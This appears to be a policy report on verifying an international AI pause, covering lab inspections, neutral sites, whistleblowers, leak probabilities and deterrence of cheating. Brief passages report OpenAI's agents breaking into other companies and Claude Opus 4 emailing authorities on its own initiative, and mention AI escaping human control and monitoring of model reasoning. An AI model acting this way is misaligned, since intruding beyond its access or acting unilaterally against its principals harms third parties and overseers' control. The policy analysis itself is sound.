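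AI companies already collect much of the information inspectors would need. Choussat and Khoja say most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that used the most computing power and ask what each was for. They could also use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones, to search the records for possible violations.

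Whole-lab inspection would let governments enforce rules that no meter could check. Inspectors could limit how long AI agents work on research without supervision, or confirm that post-training taught a model only permitted skills, such as resisting misuse. They could also catch mislabelled research, one of the main weaknesses in the compute accounts that the AI Futures Project proposed, by comparing a project's official category with what staff had written about it. The two countries could begin inspections before engineers had finished designing tamper-proof hardware. Choussat and Khoja think whole-lab inspection alone could support a slowdown for many years while better tools were developed.

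The case for inspections is strongest for companies whose governments want them to comply. Inspectors would see only what passed through the company's systems, and employees directed to cheat could use other computers or meet elsewhere. Scher proposes secure workplaces without personal devices to make this harder, but a government could still put its secret project in a different organisation. Choussat and Khoja reply that auditing chip suppliers would reveal any large hidden project, but a project could break a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP without being large. Using AI reviewers adds another risk, because inspectors would need to know that nobody had manipulated the AI and that it could recognise forbidden work.

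The most common objection is that inspectors would steal trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that inspecting whole labs would expose little that a determined rival state couldn't already get. Employees change jobs and publish research, companies share breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks.

There is evidence that some of the leakage is real. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a congressional committee on China, said that Chinese developers' unauthorised distillation of American models (training a model on another model's answers) was becoming more common and more sophisticated. But distillation copies only some of a model's abilities and does not reveal the code that produced it. Theft is also slow and incomplete, and a company can take steps to stop it. An inspector with permission to search every message and code repository would learn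 more, and faster. If American companies are ahead, they would also reveal more than they learned from access to Chinese ones.

While the pause held, a rival could do little openly with a stolen method. If the pause collapsed, the rival could use everything its inspectors had learned, so whole-lab inspection would make the rival more dangerous just when it was no longer bound by any rules. Choussat and Khoja do not address this.

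### Why access is hard to grant

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general explanation for such refusals in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). As summarised in Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), states need enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Sometimes no level of access both satisfies one side and is tolerable to the other, so they can't reach an agreement even when both would prefer mutual limits to an arms race.

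This fits Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet position was. It also fits Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UN inspectors in the 1990s, which Harack and colleagues attribute to his concern that inspections would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this a political choice. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests why governments might choose to go without oversight.

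The problem is worst when satellites and spies cannot show whether forbidden work is taking place, and that work shares buildings with legitimate work. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. A data centre is in between. It is easy to see, but its uses are hard to tell apart, and one cluster may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

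Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better analysis tools make the problem worse. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run in a set of records can also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially if it combines the records with satellite images and job advertisements. The monitored country must also consider what future tools will extract from data the inspectors have stored. It therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

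This cycle is plausible, but the history of nuclear testing shows that better tools can also break it. Once research had lowered the American count of Soviet earthquakes, the United States asked for fewer inspections. The effect of a new tool depends on whether it improves detection more than it improves spying, and Daley does not measure this for AI.

Daley's example is also an agreement that lets both sides continue large training runs if they declare them. A strict pause would leave fewer experiments to learn about, and inspectors could ask for simpler evidence, so the cycle should be weaker. It would not disappear, because a country's use of existing models for military or intelligence work would still be sensitive.

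### Managed access and neutral sites

Managed access lets inspectors into a site while the host controls what they see. The host might cover equipment, close some rooms or let inspectors weigh and measure an object without looking inside. Officials who ran practice challenge inspections at British government sites concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access. They also found that inspectors became suspicious that a host who seemed too helpful was leading them away from something.

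Inspections should work fairly well in data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests visiting only the largest clusters, where inspectors would check randomly chosen racks for tampering with remote monitors. Harack and colleagues think that an inspector walking through a data centre would notice little beyond the layout, equipment and connections they came to check. Daley points out that the number of chips may be a military secret. However, a country that refused to disclose it could not join a pause based on counting chips. Governments could reduce the remaining risk by keeping military equipment out of the buildings that inspectors visit.

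Limiting what inspectors learn is harder in a laboratory, because the evidence they need is often information the company wants to keep secret. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research. The company could instead keep records and hand over selected ones when inspectors ask, which would be easier to accept but would provide weaker evidence.

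Human reviewers could handle the doubtful cases, but they would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues consider letting reviewers examine sensitive files in a sealed facility and report only a yes or no. Afterwards, the reviewers might be banned from working for any government or major AI company for several years. In the most extreme version, they would live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would rarely be workable. Microsoft and Huawei offer a milder precedent, as they already let governments examine their source code in controlled rooms.

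The sealed facility could be a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides helped to secure. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. A company could send encrypted files there for computers to check. Each side would learn only whether the files complied with the rules. Either side could destroy the machines' memory if the other tried to seize the building.

This would answer much of Coe and Vaynman's objection for files and training records. It would also limit the stored data that worries Daley, but not what each side could infer from other sources. Harack and colleagues say such a facility's security problems have no publicly known robust solutions, because few if any institutions can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. A neutral site also would not reveal what researchers are doing at the laboratory, so it could not replace resident inspectors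 there.

Harack and colleagues suggest that countries could eventually move some of their ordinary AI computing to neutral sites as well. Inspectors could then check the work on site, and a country that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it kept there.

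## Insiders: whistleblowers, interviews and defectors

Inspectors and sensors cover only the places that somebody has declared or discovered. The people who work on a secret project know where it is, and any of them could report it. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to work and cites strong precedent, but the record is mixed. Insiders have exposed programmes that nothing else had exposed, though often only after many years, and one informant's fabrications helped to justify a war.

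### From a worker's knowledge to usable evidence

Most people on a secret project know only part of it. An electrician knows how much power the building draws, a buyer knows how many chips arrived, and an engineer may know everything about the model but not that the chips are missing from the register. Managers can also tell staff that the work is exempt. Verifiers therefore need either a witness who knows both what the project is doing and that the rules forbid it, or several witnesses whose accounts they can combine.

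Scher suggests two inexpensive ways to make more people useful witnesses. Researchers would learn what the agreement forbids and where to report a breach, and leaders would publicly declare that taking part in one is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

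The witness then needs to reach someone who can act on the report without exposing them. That person has to establish whether the witness had access, and then find something they can check independently. For an AI project, this might be an address, chip serial numbers or a copy of a training log. Researchers need to write down their ideas and results, so a search of offices and computers may also find records of the work. Scher proposes international warrants for these searches, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance.

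Copying a log is especially risky for an insider, because it may break the law and tends to narrow the list of suspects. Many insiders will therefore offer only their word, and verifiers will have to judge how far to trust it.

### How long programmes stayed hidden

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, in the 1970s. In the same years it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed such weapons and employed about 30,000 people at its peak. The convention had no inspectors. Western governments had grounds for suspicion, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but they could not disprove the Soviet government's claim that contaminated meat was the cause.

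In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain during a trip to France. After about fifteen years of secrecy, British and American officials had an account from someone who had run part of the programme. They raised it with the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 a British and American team visited several of the sites, where their hosts denied everything. One of the hosts, Biopreparat's deputy head Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that year that it had existed. Even with a senior witness and access to the buildings, getting an admission took more than two years, and a change of government helped.

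Israel's nuclear weapons stayed officially secret for longer. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at the Dimona reactor, took dozens of photographs inside the plant before he left his job in 1985, more than 25 years after construction began. He took them to *The Sunday Times* in London. The paper had nuclear weapons experts question him and examine the pictures before it published the story in October 1986. They concluded that Israel had enough material for perhaps 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. By the time the story ran, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, including most of the first 12 in solitary confinement. Israel had not signed a treaty against nuclear weapons, and no one protected Vanunu.

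Iraq produced one defector who was mostly right and another who was wrong. The first, Hussein Kamel, was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the country's weapons programmes. When he fled to Jordan in 1995, the Iraqi government feared what he would reveal, so it handed UN inspectors hundreds of thousands of pages and admitted much more about its biological weapons. Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the stocks destroyed. He returned to Iraq in 1996 and was killed within days. In 2002, American officials arguing for war cited his defection but left out his statement about destroying the stocks.

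The other was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an engineer seeking asylum in Germany, whom intelligence officers code-named Curveball. He described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. German intelligence passed his reports to the Americans but would not let the CIA question him, and in February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council as fact. Powell mentioned other sources, but American intelligence had already marked one of them as a fabricator. A few days after Powell's speech, inspectors visited the site Curveball had described and found nothing to support his story. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

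Vanunu's case differed from Curveball's mostly in how people tested the claims. A newspaper's experts spent weeks questioning Vanunu in person with his photographs in front of them. Before the war, the Americans never met Curveball in a way that could have tested his account, and when inspectors checked it, their negative result changed nothing. A false report of a secret training run could do similar damage, because a government that believed it might leave the pause. An AI agreement would need inspectors to visit the site before anyone made an accusation, and the accuser would have to accept an empty building as evidence against the report.

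### How likely a leak is

Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same small probability p of revealing it in any one year. With N people over t years, the chance that at least one of them talks is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLOS ONE, 2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person who knows a secret exposes it in a given year. He worked backwards from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance revealed by Edward Snowden, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. His lowest estimate was about four in a million. For a project in which 5,000 people know the secret, that gives a 2 percent chance of exposure in a year and about 10 percent in five years.

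| People who know | Exposed within 1 year | Exposed within 5 years | Increase in p needed for an even chance within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3,500 times |
| 200 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 870 times |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 170 times |
| 5,000 | 2% | 10% | 35 times |
| 30,000 | 11% | 45% | 6 times |

Critics found several problems with the estimate. Grimes used only secrets that had come out, which makes p look too high, since nobody can count the ones that held. But he also assumed that the whole NSA workforce of about 30,000 knew about the surveillance. If only a fraction did, each of them was more likely to talk than his figure suggests. His original formula also allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible, and he published a correction. The simpler formula above avoids that error but still assumes that people are identical and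 act independently, when in practice a leak can encourage other people to talk and an arrest can deter them.

The Soviet case is a rough check on Grimes's figure. If Biopreparat averaged 15,000 people over its first fifteen years, one senior defection in 225,000 person-years gives a p of about 4.4 in a million per person per year, which is close to Grimes's. The match is partly luck, since the average is a guess and most of the staff never had a chance to leave the country, but it suggests that Grimes's figure is reasonable for a closed state that punishes leaks severely.

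That figure is almost certainly far too low for an American AI company. Staff at these companies often talk to reporters, and hundreds of them have publicly signed letters about the risks of their own work. If each insider had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing a forbidden project, a project known to 5,000 people would have a 99 percent chance of exposure within a year, and one known to 200 people about 18 percent. Insiders are therefore a strong check on a company that cheats its own government, but a weak one on a small project that a government runs itself.

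A leak also has to come in time to stop the training run. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Grimes's estimate, the chance that one of 5,000 people would talk before the run finished is under 2 percent. Construction and preparation would give people more time to talk.

### Paying and protecting people

Scher models rewards on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has paid informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties, more than $2 billion in total. Informants can stay anonymous and have legal protection against retaliation.

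The evidence suggests that rewards make insiders more likely to talk, but not by as much as exposing a secret state project would require. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees brought 41 percent of cases to light in health care, where the law often gives informants a share of what the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. This roughly threefold difference is in employees' share of the cases, not in how likely each employee was to talk. If rewards did triple Grimes's figure for p, the chance that any one insider exposes the project in a given year, a project of 5,000 people would have about a 6 percent chance of exposure in one year and 26 percent in five. For an even chance within a year, p would have to be 35 times Grimes's figure.

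The SEC's formula, which gives informants a share of the fine, would also work badly against a government. A company that broke a pause might pay a $1 billion fine, from which an informant could collect $100 million or more. A state pays no fine, so the parties to an agreement would need their own fund and a fixed reward. Someone reporting on their own government would also want to leave the country first. Scher suggests extending asylum to the informant's family so that they aren't left behind as hostages. But such offers also attract people who make up claims. Curveball, who made up his, was applying for asylum, and the SEC receives more than ten thousand tips a year and pays for only a small fraction of them.

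Instead of waiting for volunteers, verifiers could interview researchers likely to be involved in forbidden work. Scher proposes this, with someone from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. The observer is a serious weakness, because few people will admit to a state secret in front of an official of that state. Interviews could still be useful if several people gave conflicting accounts of dates or projects. Lie detectors are a poor supplement. The CIA and NSA use them on all their staff, but the US National Research Council's 2003 review did not find them reliable for screening. Scher would treat a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further.

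Scher also proposes that, at regular intervals, five or more employees from different divisions each sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, similarly makes chief executives certify financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Attestations cost almost nothing, but Scher says they would not stop a highly competent adversary. They would probably be useful mainly because a manager who wanted to cheat would have to find several people willing to risk prison or keep the signers from finding out.

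Police could also run sting operations, posing as a covert training project to see who would work for it or rent it chips. This would suit a country enforcing the pause at home, but foreign agents who tried it would look like spies.

### What the law protects

No general American law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Federal statutes mostly cover reports about particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. But AI researchers often worry about dangerous conduct that no law forbids. Companies also use contracts to keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage.

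The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Chuck Grassley and five other senators, would change this. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites restrictive severance and secrecy agreements as the reason for the bill. The bill would protect current and former staff and contractors who report a breach of federal law in AI development, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. An employer who retaliated would have to give the person their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

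If a pause were federal law, a report of a forbidden training run would clearly qualify for protection under the bill. If the pause were only a promise among companies, an employee would have to argue that breaking it was dangerous. The bill offers no rewards. It protects reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but it doesn't list journalists, outside evaluators or foreign inspectors.

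California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers less. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, which Sayidali and colleagues note are limited to dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. This strengthens the case for the proposal to put compute accounts into the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, because an employee who reported that the accounts were false would then probably be reporting a breach of the law.

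In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws to their employer or the authorities, and in some cases to the public. It has covered the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since late 2025. Neither law provides rewards for reporting. The AI Act exempts most research before a model reaches the market, and all purely military work, so people who report a secret training run might not be protected.

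Chinese law encourages informants who help the state. In 2019 the State Council called for heavy rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations, and market regulators can pay up to one million yuan (about $140,000). These schemes serve domestic regulators. A Chinese engineer who told an international body about a government project would risk prosecution under state secrets and espionage laws. In January 2020, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang merely for warning colleagues about a new virus.

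An American engineer on a classified project would face much the same problem. Intelligence staff can take complaints to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to Chinese inspectors. A pause agreement between states would therefore need a clause making it legal in each country to report violations to the joint inspectorate. Governments could sign such a clause quickly, but it would take much longer to convince engineers in either country that it would be honoured.

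### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 the AI industry argued over whom a safety researcher may talk to. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the end of September OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

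OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no specifics publicly. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect it with METR or the July incident.

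The researchers' accounts are more detailed. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, says that she had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. All three denied leaking to the press.

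Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same information again, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. None of the three claimed to have reported a hidden violation, so they were not whistleblowers in the usual sense. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said the reason was unrelated, and outsiders couldn't settle that dispute either.

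A rule could have settled one point on which the two sides differ. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say staff were still developing the policies for the METR investigation as it went on. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The Senate bill would not have helped Korbak, since METR is not a regulator. Yet proposals for embedded evaluators, including one that Altman backed in September, depend on staff talking freely to organisations like METR. If employees can lose their jobs over how they answer an evaluator's questions, most will say as little as possible, and the evaluator will learn mainly what the company chooses to show. An agreement could protect good-faith answers to accredited evaluators and list in writing the few subjects that are off limits.

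Some insiders go straight to the public. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that US lawmakers called for new rules in September after an Anthropic researcher spoke out about AI escaping human control. Publicity can move politicians, but verifiers need facts about particular sites or training runs, and insiders usually need a confidential channel to share them.

### When AI systems do the research

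Everything above depends on how many people know the secret. Scher observes that a covert project now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the research. Fifty people might then run a project that used to take thousands. At Grimes's rate, their secret would have a 0.1 percent chance of coming out within five years.

A secret data center would still need electricians, cooling engineers and chip dealers, whose work is harder to automate than programming. Mordechai Vanunu, who exposed Israel's nuclear weapons program, was a technician. These workers might not know what the building was for, but a report of an unregistered hall full of AI chips would be enough to justify an inspection, and it could reveal a site that satellites and power records had missed. Rewards aimed at building trades and hardware suppliers may therefore remain useful for longer than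 rewards aimed at scientists.

AI workers could be easier to monitor than human workers at declared sites, because computers can record all of an AI's instructions and output. One person with access to those records could copy far more evidence than Vanunu could photograph. Scher also notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

AI systems might also act as informants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests building models that refuse to help violate an agreement. It considers this probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed the authorities when testers gave it unusual freedom and evidence of serious wrongdoing. A government running a secret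 project would try to train out this behaviour and would keep its models off the internet, so other states could not rely on the models to report violations.

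## Responding to a violation, and whether cheating would pay

A government might learn of a violation from an insider, an inspection or a gap in the compute accounts. The prospect of discovery deters cheating only if discovery would come in time and lead to serious consequences for the violator. During the nuclear test moratorium, Fred Iklé, who later ran the US government's arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that a potential violator will accept the risk of detection unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

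### The break-even point

Suppose a party is deciding whether to cheat and measures every outcome against staying in the pause. If it succeeds, it gains G. If others catch it in time, it loses C. Writing d for the chance that they catch it in time, cheating brings on average

(1 − d) × G − d × C

Cheating pays when this is above zero, which happens when

d < G / (G + C)

Here are two examples with invented values. A company expects to earn $2 billion from a secretly trained model if it isn't caught, and to lose $6 billion in fines and cancelled chip contracts if it is. Cheating is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below 2/(2 + 6), or 25 percent. A government values a secret lead over its rival at 50 units and expects to lose 10 to sanctions if caught, so cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 50/(50 + 10), or 83 percent.

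Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower, again with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from staying in, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from a return to open racing. G is therefore 0.7 and C is 1.5, which puts the break-even chance of detection at about 32 percent. At that level, about 68 percent of attempts would succeed if anyone made them, so a government that could not tolerate even one success would want a much higher chance of detection.

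### Catching a run before it ends

If verifiers have a 10 percent chance of detecting a secret training run each month, their chance of detecting it within t months is 1 − 0.9^t. They would catch a ten-month run about 65 percent of the time and a one-month run 10 percent of the time. On average, the company in the first example would lose by attempting a run of three months or more and gain from a shorter one.

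If better sensors doubled the monthly chance of detection to 20 percent, verifiers would still miss four out of five one-month runs. They would need a 65 percent monthly chance to catch one-month runs as often as the original sensors catch ten-month runs. Making a run take ten times as long would raise the chance of catching it just as much, without better sensors. Measures that leave a violator with fewer chips, such as tracking new chips from the factory, lengthen the run and can therefore matter as much as better detection.

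Governments also need time to respond. If they take two months to act on an alarm, an alarm in the last two months of a run comes too late to stop it. The chance of catching the ten-month run in time then falls to 57 percent, and a run of two months or less could not be stopped. By contrast, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that would report violations almost immediately. A violator would then have perhaps a few hours to gain a decisive advantage.

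### What the others could do

Publicity is the easiest response and probably the weakest. The injured country would publish its evidence and hope that other governments' disapproval hurt the violator. In a 1961 article, Iklé doubted that disapproval would lead to action that damaged the violator, because "memory is so short". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) compares his article with the next forty years of arms control.

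Economic sanctions do more damage, but many countries have to keep them up. Iklé expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and thought the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Roberts is more hopeful. He cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who said sanctions played an important part in getting North Korea to make the decisions Washington wanted in the 1990s. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Roberts also observes that governments rarely help enforce a treaty when the violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's.

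An AI project depends most on chips, so one response to a violation would be to cut off the supply. Choussat and Khoja suggest export controls or sabotage of key suppliers if either the United States or China refused inspections. But chips already in a data centre would keep running, so a cutoff could not stop a run that had only a few months left. The United States also already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. If an agreement eased those restrictions, Washington could threaten to reimpose them.

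Sabotage could stop a training run already under way. Choussat and Khoja mention corrupting the training data and attacking the chips with malware, as the Stuxnet worm attacked Iranian centrifuges. Some strategists would rely mainly on the threat of sabotage to restrain states, an approach called mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, covertly if they could and by physical attack as a last resort.

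According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a threat needs a clear red line that others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the sabotage. It also needs security at AI companies to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think the threat of sabotage deserves study because it might gain time, but they see two serious weaknesses. The threat could lead to war, especially if data centres became so well protected that attackers could only use missiles. It would also become less effective as better algorithms and distributed training made large data centres unnecessary. An article in Lawfare adds that a country falling behind in a decisive race has a strong incentive to attack first. Whether that country could disable a rival's AI without starting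 a full-scale war is hotly disputed.

The remaining response is for the others to resume their own training. Iklé called this kind of measure restorative, because it returns everyone to where they would have been without the agreement. He thought it a poor deterrent and summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Resumption deters only a party that wants the pause to continue. A violator that places no value on the pause loses nothing when it ends, so C in the formula is zero and cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Iklé therefore favoured punitive measures, in which the injured country would spend more on its own defence than it had before the agreement and accept the risk of a faster arms race.

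### Weak evidence and false alarms

Gan's model assumes that every finding is true and public. Real accusations can be disputed, and Roberts gives two American examples. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. In 1998 the Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and could not convince critics that the factory had made weapons. Many allies concluded that American evidence was unreliable. Roberts suspects that some also found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

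False alarms weaken deterrence as well as diplomacy. Let f be the chance that the others punish a party that has kept the rules. Complying now costs f × C on average, and the break-even point becomes

d = (G + f × C) / (G + C)

If the company in the first example had a 10 percent chance of being punished even if it complied, the detection rate needed to deter it would rise from 25 to about 33 percent. If f equaled d, companies would be equally likely to be punished whether or not they cheated, so punishment would deter nobody.

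When cheating is rare, alarms are hard to interpret. Suppose, as an illustration, that a rival has a 2 percent chance of cheating in a given year, that verifiers catch 65 percent of cheats, and that they wrongly accuse an honest party in 5 percent of years. Then 1.3 percent of years would bring a true alarm and 4.9 percent a false one, so about four alarms in five would be false. If every alarm ended the pause, it would have about a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten years even if all parties were honest.

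The parties can reduce this danger by checking an alarm before they act on it, but each check takes up time before the run ends. A long breakout time helps here too, because it leaves room for a site visit and an explanation. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They could, for instance, agree on an immediate visit after any alarm, temporary restrictions on chips if the host refused the visit, and resumption only after confirmation. A host that knew this would have less reason to stall, and an accuser would find it harder to use a doubtful report as an excuse to leave.

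### If a lead were permanent

All of this works only if G is moderate. Some strategists expect the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough military and economic superiority to dominate everyone else for good. If the government in the second example valued that at 1,000 units and still expected to lose 10 from sanctions, verifiers would need a 99 percent chance of catching it in time to deter it. With a 10 percent chance of detection each month, they would reach 99 percent only if the forbidden run took almost four years.

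The leader might also refuse to join. Daley says that a country expecting a lasting first-mover advantage would not want even an arrangement that only warned its rivals of large training runs, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, similarly objects that Beijing wants agreements on AI because it intends to cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. The legal systems do differ, and leaks are probably more likely from an American company than from a Chinese state project. But an American government could also run a secret project, and cheating succeeds only if the cheater can hide enough chips. The objection is a strong reason not to rely on promises, though it is weaker against an agreement whose checks don't depend on Chinese courts.

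One reply to the problem of a permanent lead is that racing might end in disaster for the winner as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. The paper compares the cost of that disaster with the value of winning safely.

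For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning | What each state prefers |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | To race, even if the other pauses |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | To pause if the other pauses, and race if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | To pause, even if the other races |

Between 1.6 and 8.9, neither state wants to cheat if it trusts the other to comply. G is then negative, and the states need reassurance more than punishment. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race as this kind of trust dilemma and concludes that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. It would mainly have to establish some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other comply.

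The results are less encouraging when one state is far ahead. The leader then pauses readily, but the laggard pauses only if it thinks losing control is more than about four times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. Their leader is willing to pause and Daley's is reluctant because the two analyses make different assumptions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause slows a state down but the contest still ends with a winner, so a strong leader can be careful and still expect to win, which it could not do under a complete halt.

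Fear can also undermine the response to cheating. When Gan used a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for an unrestrained leader, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, the leader at first preferred to keep waiting after catching the follower cheating, because a race seemed worse than losing. Its threat to restart became credible only after six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. When Gan used 25 percent instead, the threat was credible from the start, but the pause was worth so little that the countries would hardly pay for any monitoring. Shared fear helps a pause most when it is strong enough to make stopping worthwhile, but not so strong that a party would tolerate cheating to avoid a race.

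Another reply is that a lead may not last or bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that slightly better AI probably wouldn't be enough to dominate a rival, and that a country might need to be many generations ahead. Rivals could prevent that through sabotage or by stealing models, which AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from doing. A government that raced too fast could also lose control of its own AI, and then it would not gain dominance.

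Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of these points is conclusive. If AI systems soon improve themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months could become a large one before anyone had time to steal the models. The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI would improve itself and how quickly better software could produce better weapons, and nobody has observed either. As long as governments are unsure, they may place less value on winning. Roussel and colleagues find that greater uncertainty about the outcome makes mutual restraint easier. In their formulas, doubling the uncertainty cuts the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

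Repeated dealings can raise C, because a cheater gives up the future benefits of the pause. Suppose the government that values a secret lead at 50 units also values each year of the pause at 5. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a forum post by a Plan A co-author, cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. At that rate, roughly 7 percent a year, the future years of the pause are worth about 70 units. Adding the sanctions raises C to 80 and lowers the break-even chance from 83 to 38 percent. If the government thought the pause had only a 50 percent chance of surviving each year, the break-even chance would be 77 percent.

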